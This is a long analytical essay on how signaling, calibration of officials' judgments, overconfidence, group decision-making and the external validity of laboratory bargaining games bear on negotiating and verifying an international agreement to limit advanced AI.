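Governments also send signals to allies, who want to know that a protector would fight for them. Belief in the protector's resolve is only part of what an ally needs. *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a commentary on Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg's article "Trivial Tripwires?", credits them with treating reassurance as a product of both resolve and capability, so that some military activities reassure allies more than others.

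A tripwire is a small force stationed where an invader would have to attack it, so that its losses would draw its home country into the war. If such a force makes an ally 90 percent sure that the protector would fight, but the protector has only a 30 percent chance of arriving in time to save the ally, the chance of a successful rescue is 27 percent. If a larger force offshore means a 60 percent chance that the protector would fight and a 70 percent chance that it would succeed, the chance of rescue is 42 percent. The larger force therefore reassures the ally more, even though the tripwire is a better signal of resolve.

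Allies can also believe a promise but dislike what it implies. In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, credible American nuclear guarantees made respondents fear that the United States would draw their country into a conflict. The guarantees also increased support for spending more on British nuclear weapons, though they might have been expected to make such spending seem less necessary.

Rivals in an arms agreement must similarly multiply two probabilities, because a government may sincerely intend to hold back but be unable to make its companies or armed forces comply. If observers think it is 80 percent likely to be sincere and 60 percent likely to succeed in enforcing the limit, they should put the probability of compliance at only 48 percent. A costly signal raises their estimate of the government's sincerity but not of its ability to enforce the limit.

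### Rivals who doubt good news

Most of the experiments on costly signals concern threats, and people may judge peaceful gestures by a stricter standard. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, tested this with a representative sample of the American public. When another country mobilized a small part of its army, respondents took it as credible evidence of hostility, but they did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. Kim calls this a negativity bias.

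The pattern would be very bad for agreements on restraint, but it need not be irrational. Suppose an observer thinks a rival is 60 percent likely to be hostile. If 30 percent of hostile states and 5 percent of peaceful ones would mobilize a small force, seeing a mobilization should raise the estimate to 90 percent. If 30 percent of hostile states and 50 percent of peaceful ones would withdraw a large force, perhaps because the hostile ones can send it back next month, seeing a withdrawal should lower the estimate only to 47 percent. It can be rational to give a small threat more weight than a large concession if peaceful states rarely make threats and hostile states often make concessions. To show a bias, a researcher would have to compare how observers react to good and bad news that is equally informative.

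Kahneman and Renshon describe a tendency to attribute a distrusted rival's friendly acts to circumstances, which is one reason to expect a real bias. In terms of Bayes' rule, suspicious observers assume that an insincere rival in the same circumstances would have made the same concession, so their estimate stays at 40 percent. A more generous concession won't help, because the observers will just infer stronger pressure from circumstances.

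The sender may not realize that its signal looks weaker to its rival. Suppose a government that scraps some of its missiles believes that 90 percent of sincere governments would do so, but only 10 percent of cheats. It will expect its rival's trust to rise from 40 percent to 86 percent. If the rival thinks that 60 percent of cheats would scrap the missiles, its trust will rise only to 50 percent. The sender thinks its gesture was unmistakable, so it may conclude that the rival never wanted an agreement. Acheson's misjudgment of how China saw the advance in Korea suggests that senders make this mistake even when the stakes are very high.

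Bad news can also quickly cancel good news. One gesture might raise an observer's trust from 40 to 67 percent. If the observer then discovers something six times as likely from a cheat as from a sincere partner, such as an undeclared weapons site, its trust falls to 25 percent, which is lower than before the gesture. A sincere government could therefore lose more trust through one careless omission than it gained from a deliberate and costly concession.

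In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so a state that holds back takes a risk. Restraint is more convincing as a sign of sincerity when the risk is greater, but fewer governments then dare to show it. Suppose an observer thinks a government is 40 percent likely to be sincere. If holding back is nearly safe, 90 percent of sincere governments and 60 percent of cheats might do it, so seeing restraint raises the observer's estimate only to 50 percent. If holding back is very dangerous, perhaps 30 percent of sincere governments and 3 percent of cheats would do it. Restraint then raises the estimate to 87 percent, but 70 percent of sincere governments never show it.

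### Testing belief in restraint

None of these experiments measures whether officials believe a rival's sincere restraint as much as they should. It is hard to say how much they should, because nobody knows what share of real governments would have faked a given gesture. In a laboratory, researchers can know what share of participants fake it. Yoder and Haynes have already studied signals of reassurance under the security dilemma in an experimental economics laboratory, and officials could take part in a similar experiment.

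Researchers would randomly assign senders payoffs that reward either keeping or breaking an agreement. Each sender would decide whether to pay for a gesture of restraint. Receivers would estimate the chance that the sender would keep the agreement, before and after seeing the gesture, and would earn more for accurate estimates. The researchers could then compare these estimates with how often senders who made the gesture kept the agreement. If 75 percent of them did and the receivers' average estimate was 50 percent, the receivers would be too suspicious.

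Some receivers would learn that the sender was an official from a rival power, and others would learn nothing about the sender. The most useful version of the experiment would also tell half of the receivers how often each type of sender had made the gesture in earlier sessions. If the distrust of rivals disappeared among receivers who had these figures, it would have come from different assumptions about how often cheats make the gesture, and better information could correct it. If officials who knew the figures still discounted a rival's gesture, they would be showing the bias that Kahneman and Renshon describe, and more expensive gestures would do little to overcome it.

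People's stated probabilities vary a lot. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a study would need about 100 officials in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them, and about 400 in each to detect a 5-point difference. A 5-point difference would matter mainly to officials whose trust was already close to the level at which cooperating is the better choice.

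Declassified records would help check the laboratory findings. Historians could collect a rival's private intelligence estimates from before and after a government cut its forces, and compare them with what that government's archives later showed about its intentions. Governments probably make such cuts when they expect a rival to be receptive, so the records would tend to make rivals look more trusting than they are. If estimates barely changed even in those records after sincere and costly cuts, it would be hard to argue that the suspicion in Kim's survey is limited to the public.

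## Are officials overconfident, and does it favor conflict?

An official can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still misread a rival if her initial probabilities are wrong. When she says a rival is 90 percent likely to be cheating, she may be right nine times in ten or just over half the time. Two of the largest studies of such judgments, one from military colleges and one from a Canadian intelligence unit, found opposite results.

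### Scoring a probability

A general who gives a battle a 70 percent chance of success and then loses may have judged badly or had bad luck. Researchers therefore pool many judgments and measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of statements that prove true.

The Brier score measures accuracy one judgment at a time. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who says 90 percent scores:

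- if the statement is true, (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if the statement is false, (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower Brier scores are better. An official who assigns 90 percent to each of ten statements averages 0.09 if nine are true. If only six are true, she averages 0.33, and she would have averaged 0.24 by saying 60 percent each time. Answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25 whether or not the statements are true, so anyone who scores above 0.25 would have done better by doing that.

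### Officials who were too sure

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School, where officers at about the rank of colonel study alongside civilians from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. The colleges ran the surveys as part of their courses, and in most cohorts more than 90 percent took part, so self-selection is a much smaller concern than among the American politicians Sheffer and colleagues surveyed.

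Each official judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Some officials answered in words that American intelligence agencies use, such as "almost certain". In total, the officials made 63,130 assessments.

| What officials said | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 57% |
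| 10 percent | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials claimed complete certainty by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge. But their overconfidence cancelled it out, and 96 percent of them would have improved their scores by being less certain of every answer.

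All nineteen cohorts were overconfident. So were 775 Mechanical Turk workers who took the same survey as one of the War College cohorts, and to about the same degree. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* adds that Friedman has found similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals. A career in security policy doesn't seem to cure overconfidence, possibly because officials get too little feedback on the accuracy of their judgments. A negotiator learns within days that the other side has rejected her offer, but she may never learn how many of her "90 percent" judgments were wrong. Friedman notes that people easily develop illusions of skill without such feedback.

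Friedman's surveys have two limits that matter for AI talks. The officials were answering a quiz and put in less effort than they would for a real decision. They also all came from countries linked to NATO, and he says nobody can know whether the results apply to states such as China.

### A tilt toward yes

The officials were worse at recognizing false statements than true ones. To check that the wording of particular questions hadn't caused this, Friedman asked half of a group for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110, and the total exceeded 100 on 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, or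 that they tend to agree with whatever a questioner suggests.

This makes the choice of question important for a treaty. Suppose an official will keep to an AI agreement only if she thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to comply. She may say 55 percent when asked how likely the rival is to comply, and also 55 percent when asked how likely it is to cheat. She would then cooperate after the first question and defect after the second. Governments generally tell their intelligence agencies to look for cheating, so this bias would usually make officials more suspicious.

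Friedman recommends that analysts weigh several explanations at once. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but it was using them to build conventional rockets. An analyst who notices an unexplained rise in a data center's power use could divide 100 percent probability among a forbidden training run, a permitted one and ordinary commercial traffic, instead of estimating only the chance of a violation.

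Officials also scored better after spending an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. The randomly chosen officials who did this before the survey averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who went straight to the questions, and 91 percent of the improvement came from greater caution. The average trained official still did worse than someone who answered 50 percent to every question. Each official took only one survey, so the improvement may not have lasted beyond the session, and Friedman wants repeated surveys to find out.

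### Analysts who were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made as part of their work between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. One put the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months at 1 in 10. Experts from outside the analysts' division later checked what had happened.

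Of 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, 94 percent fell on the correct side of 50 percent. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the same average probability. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

The two studies therefore suggest opposite corrections. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat its probability as closer to 60 percent than to 90. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts by changing 75 percent to 90 and 90 percent to certainty. A government that applied Friedman's advice to those forecasts would have lost useful information. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies against copying their correction without first studying their own record.

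Excessive caution can also prevent cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of about 0.53, a player should cooperate only if the other is at least 80 percent likely to reciprocate. If an analyst reports 75 percent when the evidence supports 90, her government will defect when it should have cooperated.

### Why a quiz and an intelligence report may differ

An obvious difference between Friedman's surveys and the Canadian forecasts is the effort involved. Friedman describes his surveys as a measure of intuition. Each Canadian forecast began with one specialist, who usually consulted other experts, and a manager had the final say.

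The analysts also chose what to predict, while Friedman's officials had to answer whatever he asked. About 16 percent of the analysts' unconditional forecasts were worded too vaguely to assign a probability, and about 20 percent of those with a probability had ambiguous outcomes. Leaving these forecasts out could have made the analysts look more accurate, but when Mandel and Barnes counted the vague ones as 50 percent, the average score rose only to 0.097.

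The Canadian data don't fit well with the explanation that the analysts were underconfident because their questions were easy. People tend to be overconfident about hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, about easy ones, but these analysts were most cautious about the hard questions. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) studied a larger set of reports, with 2,013 forecasts that could be scored. The analysts were again accurate and underconfident, and the study found no support for the idea that easy topics explained their skill.

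Mandel and Barnes think accountability matters more. An analyst has to defend her forecasts to her manager and to skeptical readers across the government, and confident mistakes count against her. In the Southampton experiment, group members became more competitive when they had to answer to their own side. But those students expected their teammates to want a win, whereas an analyst's readers want her to be right. So accountability may produce caution or aggression, depending on what the audience rewards. Nobody had the same people complete a quiz and write reviewed forecasts, so we can only guess how much each factor contributes.

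Review doesn't guarantee caution either. Friedman discusses Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Proliferation is the subject closest to the question inspectors would face under an AI treaty, namely who is secretly building what. Friedman also discusses Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner's study of 99 American forecasts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

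Leaders may also rely on intuition even when good analysis is available. Friedman's example is the invasion of Iraq. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration approved it without much systematic study of the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilize the country.

### When both sides expect to win

Overconfidence can stop two governments from reaching a deal that would benefit both. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Any split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than a fight, so they have 20 points of room to bargain. The more they both overrate their chances, the smaller that room gets, until no split looks better than fighting to both.

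| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Least each will accept | Total of the two demands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 80 |
| 60% | 50 | 100 |
| 70% | 60 | 120 |

If each government puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, their demands add up to more than the prize. Both would rather fight, although at least one of them must be wrong about its chances. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. A little of it doesn't prevent a deal, because the two estimates have to exceed 100 percent by enough to outweigh the costs of fighting. In this example, they can total 120 percent before bargaining fails.

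Officials' answers to Friedman's paired questions added up to 110 percent on average. If two opposing officials' estimates of their chances of winning also added up to 110 percent, that bias alone could block an agreement only if the two sides' combined costs of fighting were less than a tenth of the prize. But his questions were about facts in which officials had no personal stake, and they might well show a stronger bias when estimating their own country's chances.

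Excess certainty doesn't produce mutual optimism if both sides have the same evidence. Suppose the evidence gives country A a 60 percent chance of winning a conflict, officials in both countries exaggerate this to 80, and each side would give up 10 percent of what is at stake to avoid fighting. A will then demand at least 70 percent, and B will accept as little as 10. They can still agree, though B will get a worse deal than the evidence justifies. Bargaining breaks down when each side exaggerates different evidence. In an AI race the two sides would have very different evidence, because each government would know much more about its own laboratories' secret progress than about the other's.

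Johnson and colleagues argued that when only one side is overconfident, that side can even benefit. If A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and B correctly thinks its own chance is 50 percent, A demands 60 percent of what is in dispute, B will settle for 40, and A gets the larger share without a fight. A government can't count on such gains, because it doesn't know whether its rival is equally overconfident.

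Misplaced confidence about safety can be more damaging than misplaced confidence about winning, because it removes the reason to compromise. Suppose two governments are competing for a prize worth 100, and the only cost of an AI race is a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe worth −300 to each. The expected cost is 60, so even a government that expects to win 70 percent of the time will accept any share above 10. If each government believes its own scientists have reduced the risk to 2 percent, the expected cost falls to 6. Each then demands at least 64, and no agreement is possible because the demands add up to more than 100.

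### Throwing good money after bad

A government may also keep racing because it has already spent so much. Economists hold that such sunk costs should not affect what to do next. If a program has spent $50 billion, and another $10 billion would bring back only $6 billion, a sensible government would stop. But people often continue, especially if stopping would embarrass them.

*Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon, 2015) tested whether fear of losing status, meaning one's standing in a hierarchy, makes people more likely to keep investing in a losing cause. The participants were political and military leaders in the Senior Executive Fellows program at Harvard's Kennedy School, and demographically similar people from the Boston area. They played the "Island Game", set in a story about war and peace, in which they repeatedly chose whether to invest more real money as their losses grew or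 walk away. Some of them first faced a threat to their status.

Participants facing the threat wasted more money on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon found a clearer pattern when he separated participants by power. Low-power participants wasted considerably more money when they feared losing status, while high-power participants' decisions did not significantly worsen. The results were similar whether he measured power by people's actual authority or by how powerful they felt.

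This is mildly reassuring about heads of government, who have more authority than almost anyone. But Renshon could assign the threat to status at random, but not power itself. People who stay calm when their status is at risk may be more likely to rise to senior posts, so their calm may not come from holding power. He also cites research in which power made people overconfident in their decisions and led them to discount advice, which made them less accurate. A leader might therefore abandon a failing AI program sooner than her staff would, yet ignore her analysts' careful forecasts.

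### Whether a group corrects its members

Discussion in a cabinet or delegation might remove individual errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three large experiments on biases that Kahneman and Renshon had linked to conflict: thinking less of a proposal because it comes from a rival, assuming that a harmful act was deliberate, and taking bigger risks to avoid a loss.

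Groups were as biased as individuals. Groups in which a leader made the final decision did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, though slightly more prone to disagree. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022) that groups may even take more risk than individuals when facing a loss.

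If groups are no more biased than individuals, these biases probably don't explain why groups compete harder in the prisoner's dilemma. Fear and greed are more likely explanations, though comparing separate experiments can't establish that.

The Canadian forecasts seem to conflict with these results, because review by managers and colleagues may have made them more accurate. Friedman reports that collaboration reduces individual biases in some studies, particularly when members bring different information, and reproduces or worsens them in others. Discussion might help most with questions that have checkable answers, such as whether a government will fall within a year. When a cabinet argues about whether a rival's act was hostile, the members may share the same suspicion, and they may never learn if they are wrong.

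### Bad judgment and bad faith

An official may defect because she misjudges the facts or because she prefers to. Two officials might each play the repeated dilemma with a partner who is 50 percent likely to reciprocate. The first has a discount factor of 0.8 and should cooperate if she thinks that chance is above 14 percent, but she wrongly puts it at 5 percent and defects. The second estimates the chance correctly but has a discount factor of 0.3, so he would earn more by defecting even if his partner were certain to reciprocate, and he defects too.

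Their choices look the same, but different measures would change them. Inspections or better intelligence could show the first official that her partner was likely to comply, and she would then cooperate. The same information would not change the second official's mind, because he would cooperate only if penalties made cheating unprofitable. A treaty with only verification would fail with him, and one with only penalties might not persuade her to join.

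Friedman's surveys and the Canadian forecasts do not show how often officials resemble the second man, because nobody in them stood to gain at someone else's expense. Poor calibration also does not always favor conflict. An official who is 90 percent sure that a rival will comply, when such judgments prove right only 57 percent of the time, will trust too easily. Overconfidence favors conflict when people are too sure of their own success or of a rival's hostility. Renshon told Hodder, in an interview for *Willing to War*, that he and Kahneman did not consider cognitive biases the main explanation for decisions to go to war. He gave beliefs, values, ideology and material constraints as other important influences.

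### Linking confidence to choices

Researchers could connect these findings by giving officials a calibration survey and then having the same officials bargain in pairs. The survey would give each person an overconfidence score. Each pair would then try to agree on how to split 100 points. If they failed, they would enter a contest that deducted 10 points from each of them and gave the winner all 100.

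A coin toss would decide the contest for half of the pairs, and everyone would know the odds. A test of planning skill would decide it for the other half, and each official would privately state her chance of winning. If more pairs failed to agree when skill decided the contest, and the failures came mostly from pairs whose stated chances added up to well over 100 percent, overconfidence would be the likely cause. If as many pairs failed with the coin toss, something else would be the cause, such as the high demands that LeVeck and colleagues observed.

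The researchers could also give Friedman's two-minute lesson to a random half of the pairs facing the skill test. They would need about 600 officials, in 150 pairs with the lesson and 150 without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in failed negotiations from 40 to 25 percent. Recruiting that many through personal contacts could take years, but the four colleges in Friedman's study supplied three times as many. The officials could then play a repeated dilemma, estimating each partner's chance of cooperating before every move. If some defected despite expecting cooperation, in a game where cooperating paid better, the researchers would have to look for the explanation in their motives or their understanding of the game, rather than in overconfidence or wrong beliefs about their partners.

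## Do laboratory results carry over to negotiations between states?

None of the officials in these experiments was negotiating for a government. Using their choices to predict what governments will do assumes external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, situations, measures and settings other than those studied. External validity depends on what is being predicted. LeVeck and colleagues' game may be a good guide to how American officials would divide a budget with each other but a poor one to whether Beijing would keep a treaty. Here, the results would have to predict the choices of an official who helps her government decide whether to accept a limit on advanced AI and, years later, whether to keep to it.

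### From a survey screen to a treaty

The ultimatum game that Sheffer and colleagues ran with 1,109 politicians differs from that target in its people, choices, measures and setting.

The participants were politicians in democracies, many of them from American towns and counties. They decided once how to split an imaginary 1,000 euros, dollars or francs, whereas a government deciding on an AI limit doesn't know what the limit is worth and will face the same rival again next year. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the game simulates one-off, short-term bargaining and may be less useful for studying repeated dealings. The experiments measured offers and demands. A high demand shows that someone would risk losing a deal, but not whether they would cheat on one they had signed. Each politician answered the survey alone or with an interviewer present, without a delegation, instructions from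 a government or months of talks.

The experiment does give some evidence on how far its own results extend. The politicians' bias toward their own party appeared in all five countries and with both kinds of partner, but it was about half as large with fellow politicians as with citizens. Its direction carried over, and its size did not. (About 300 participants, mainly American local politicians, reported no party and drop out of much of this analysis.)

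The design of a game may matter more than who plays it, though researchers worry most about the players and so go to great trouble to recruit elites. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, cites work by Felix Holzmeister and others that drew on 86 studies of research methods and found that differences in experimental design and statistical analysis changed results more than differences between populations did. The bargaining games fit this pattern. Politicians' average demands ranged from 17 percent of the money with a citizen of their own party to 34 percent with a politician from an opposing party, while elites and students in LeVeck and colleagues' game differed by only 6 percent of the money.

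Holzmeister and his coauthors also found that accounting for all these sources of variation roughly doubles an estimate's standard error, the usual measure of how much it could vary by chance. The $6 gap had a standard error of about $2.20, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Doubling that to about $4.50 would give a plausible range from elites demanding $3 less than students to elites demanding $15 more. The gap is therefore good evidence about that particular game but much weaker evidence that elites bargain harder in general.

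### Honest dealing at a card show

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, model a person who cares about both money and doing right:

*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

*U* is a person's overall satisfaction with an action *a*. *W* is the part that comes from wealth, and it depends on the stakes *v*. *M* is the moral part, and it depends on the stakes (a larger theft does more harm), social norms *n*, and scrutiny *s*, meaning how closely others are watching. Laboratory participants know that someone is recording what they do, so a selfish choice reduces their satisfaction more than it would in private. The experiment therefore makes them look kinder than they are.

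List tested whether laboratory behavior carries over to real markets by studying people who trade sports cards for a living. In a laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to, much as students do in similar games. List then sent undercover buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was studying them. There, higher offers did little to improve quality unless the buyer seemed able to have the card professionally graded and likely to return.

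The dealers' kindness in the laboratory didn't carry over to the show. But verification and the prospect of future business kept them honest there, and both also sustain cooperation in open-ended games between self-interested players.

Other evidence on scrutiny is mixed. When Elizabeth Hoffman and others had people divide $10 with a stranger who could not refuse, 46 percent gave at least $3. That fell to 16 percent when even the experimenter could not learn who gave what. Levitt and List note that data from two other teams cast doubt on this result. LeVeck and colleagues kept names out of their data, so scrutiny probably inflated their elites' offers less than it otherwise might have.

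The second objection concerns stakes. In one such game of pure giving, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the typical gift from 40 percent to 20 percent. In ultimatum games in Slovakia, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth raised the sum from 60 to 1,500 koruna, about eight days' wages, and responders became more willing to accept each kind of unequal offer. But in another study, raising the sum from $10 to $40 made no perceptible difference, and Ernst Fehr and others found in Russia that fairness still mattered when the stakes were high.

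The third problem is selection, because people who volunteer for research may be more cooperative than those who don't. Some dealers who had refused List's invitation to the laboratory later sold cards to his undercover buyers. They treated these buyers somewhat worse than the volunteers did, though the difference could be due to chance. Selection also affects who takes part in real markets. Levitt and List suggest that people with strong concern for others avoid financial markets and hire agents without such scruples to handle their money.

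Levitt and List add that experimenters can't fully control which game people think they are playing. Joseph Henrich and others ran similar one-round games in 15 small-scale societies. The Orma of Kenya recognized the public goods game as a *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for a road or a school, and gave generously. A diplomat used to dealing with the same people repeatedly might likewise approach an anonymous split of $100 as if she would meet the other player again. Her choice would then reflect that habit as well as her sense of fairness.

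They also think laboratory experiments can understate cooperation, because the subjects are usually strangers who cannot talk or meet again. Family members, friends and comrades-in-arms should cooperate more than such strangers do, and so might two arms negotiators who have faced each other for ten years.

### Directions and magnitudes

The economist Colin Camerer argues that differences between the laboratory and the field change behavior less than Levitt and List suggest. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund 2015) summarizes his reply to them. When a difference does matter, he argues, experimenters can usually change the game to resemble the situation they care about, and he sees no evidence that experiments built this way fail to carry over. He also argues that results need to transfer to a particular place if the aim is to predict a policy's effect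 there, but that this question is a distraction for researchers trying to understand general principles.

His last point is hard to accept here, because anyone who uses these games to forecast treaties has a policy purpose. Kessler and Vesterlund reject it even for pure science, since a general principle has to apply outside the experiment. They think most experimenters claim only that the direction of an effect will hold elsewhere, even if its size does not. The two sides hardly differ on this, since Levitt and List, whom Kessler and Vesterlund quote, also think the direction of a laboratory finding probably carries over.

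The direction of a laboratory effect carries over to a new setting if more of the cause always pushes the result the same way and nothing in the new setting reverses it. Suppose inspections raise cooperation from 50 to 70 percent among students and from 20 to 25 percent among governments. Someone who relied on the student result would overestimate how often governments cooperate and expect four times the actual gain, but would be right that inspections help. Kessler and Vesterlund give the example of auctions for something of uncertain value, where the winner is often whoever overestimated it most. Giving bidders public information should reduce this mistake among both students and oil executives, though by different amounts.

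Guillaume Fréchette reviewed 13 studies that allow a comparison of professionals with students in standard laboratory games. The professionals came closer to the predictions of economic theory in only one of them. This weakens the claim that experienced negotiators will play as the theory predicts.

The second condition can fail. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, uncertainty about losses reversed the gap between groups and individuals, and at Southampton, accountability made players more competitive only if they belonged to a group. A researcher who ran only one version of either experiment would have missed this. How groups and accountability affect AI talks therefore depends on details that nobody has tested with governments.

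In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, a response to Camerer, Al-Ubaydli and List conclude that strong claims about generalizability must wait for more field experiments that connect the laboratory to the settings of interest. By 2026 List was defending laboratory experiments against economists who think field experiments have made them obsolete. He now treats the two as complements, because a laboratory experiment can create the exact situation a theory describes, and a field experiment shows what people do when they don't know they are being studied.

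### Do generous players do good deeds?

Researchers can test a game by checking whether people who are generous in it are also generous elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students of the University of London, for three sessions in one week. In the first, participants reported how often they did things like giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played seven games, including ultimatum and public goods games. After the third, the researchers staged an encounter with each participant outside the laboratory, in which a man asked for help carrying two boxes downstairs, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

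Eighty-eight percent of people carried the boxes, 70 percent lent their phone, and between 33 and 58 percent gave money, depending on the cause. But their decisions in the games barely predicted who would help. Of 48 correlations between game decisions and behavior outside the games, one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Game decisions correlated slightly better with what people said about their past, but none of those correlations exceeded 0.2.

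The test was weaker than the number of participants suggests, because each person saw only one scene. With about 50 people per scene, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was around 0.4 or higher. For decisions that only half the participants made, it had to be even higher. Pooling the three requests for money gave them about 180 people, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2 for the decisions everyone made, but they still detected none. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but they could have missed a weak one.

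Earlier studies that compared the same people inside and outside the laboratory have conflicting results. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez classify 7 as finding a link, 5 as finding none and 14 as mixed, and they suspect that journals publish positive results more readily. Their later published version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a meta-analysis of such studies and reaches the same conclusion about its own experiment.

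This counts against using a game to pick out trustworthy individuals. A foreign ministry would learn little about which diplomats will be flexible by having them divide $100. It counts less against experiments that change a condition and measure how average behavior changes. Even if generosity in a game does not predict who will lend a phone, expecting a longer relationship can still make most people more cooperative. The main results on repeated dilemmas come from experiments of this kind. LeVeck and colleagues' claim that elites bring a concern for equity to climate diplomacy is closer to using a game to judge individuals, because it treats behavior in a game as a sign of a lasting disposition.

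### What governments add

Negotiations between states have features that the games leave out. Some should make cooperation easier and others harder, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest that repeated contact increases cooperation. In the laboratory, experienced players cooperate far more when another round is likely, and the card dealers were honest with customers who might return. Great powers expect to deal with each other indefinitely, so in this respect one-round games understate how much they will cooperate. But James Andreoni and Rachel Croson reviewed 15 studies of games in which people contribute to a common fund, and the results were mixed. Six found more cooperation in groups that stayed together, five found more in groups that the experimenter kept reshuffling, and four found no difference.

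The effect of stakes depends on the decision. In the Slovak games, larger sums made responders more willing to accept an unequal offer, which should produce more agreements. In another experiment, two players took turns either passing a growing pot of money or grabbing it, and higher stakes caused trust to break down. That suggests higher stakes would lead to more breaches of agreements that require each side to rely on the other. In Wolf and colleagues' games of Chicken, groups competed no more than individuals did when mutual competition was disastrous. Larger stakes may therefore make governments more willing to sign an agreement and more tempted to break it, but also restrain them from racing if they believe a race would ruin both sides. These experiments used modest sums at most, so even the direction of each effect is uncertain when a country's security is at stake.

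Long preparation should reduce mistakes. Levitt and List point out that laboratory subjects are often new to the game and can't ask friends or experts for advice, while a government can spend a year on its position. With practice, students in an experiment by Embrey and colleagues made fewer erratic moves but planned to defect in an earlier round. If the same holds for ministries, preparation should help agreements with no fixed end and hurt those that expire on a known date. Goodwill also fades, so a friendly summit is unlikely to sustain a treaty for long. In a field experiment by Uri Gneezy and List, workers who received a gift worked considerably harder than others for a few hours, but no harder after that.

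A negotiator's own sense of fairness matters less if she has written instructions. Her government can also choose whom to send, and it may prefer someone tough, as Levitt and List's investors prefer agents without scruples. This should lower offers and leave less room to compromise. Representatives in Reinders Folmer and colleagues' experiment were less forgiving than individuals after an accident, but nobody had given them orders, so the evidence is indirect. Instructions could also make a delegation more forgiving, for instance by requiring it to ask for an explanation before it retaliates.

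Scrutiny makes people kinder when those watching disapprove of selfishness, but voters and colleagues often want their own side to do well, as the Southampton experiment and the elections in Milinski and colleagues' climate game suggest. Domestic audiences therefore probably make cooperation harder before a treaty is signed. Afterward they might punish a leader who breaks it, but such audience costs seem to have mattered little in the crises that Trachtenberg studied. Leaders may also misread their audiences. Sheffer and colleagues cite research showing that politicians regularly misjudge public opinion, even though their re-election depends on it.

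Ratification, the approval that a legislature gives after negotiators sign, narrows the range of possible deals. Suppose two governments are dividing 100 points and each negotiator would accept 40, which leaves 20 points of room. If each legislature insists on 48, the room shrinks to 4. If each insists on 52, no deal is possible. Fewer treaties will result, but those that pass may last longer, since their supporters have already won approval at home. No experiment here tests this. The Kyoto Protocol is at least consistent with it, because the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

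Finally, states differ in power, while most of the games give both players the same position. A strong state can do well without a deal, so it may not accept an even split. Suppose the stronger side can get 60 of 100 points on its own and the weaker side 20. Any split that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 is better for both than no deal. If the weaker side refuses less than 31, the average demand in LeVeck and colleagues' study, the stronger side can get at most 69, which rules out more than half of those splits. Unequal power therefore probably makes concern for fairness a bigger obstacle to a deal. This calculation assumes that the weaker side demands as much as players in the study did, and an experiment with unequal players could show that people lower their demands when they know they are weak.

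### Between the laboratory and the archive

Historical records show how governments acted when the stakes were real, so they are a useful check on laboratory games. Hafner-Burton recommends combining experiments with archival case studies or other observational data, and *Fair is Fair* did so. It found that prosocial bargainers behaved in much the same way in the laboratory and in European diplomacy between the wars. Agreement between such different kinds of evidence makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of the method.

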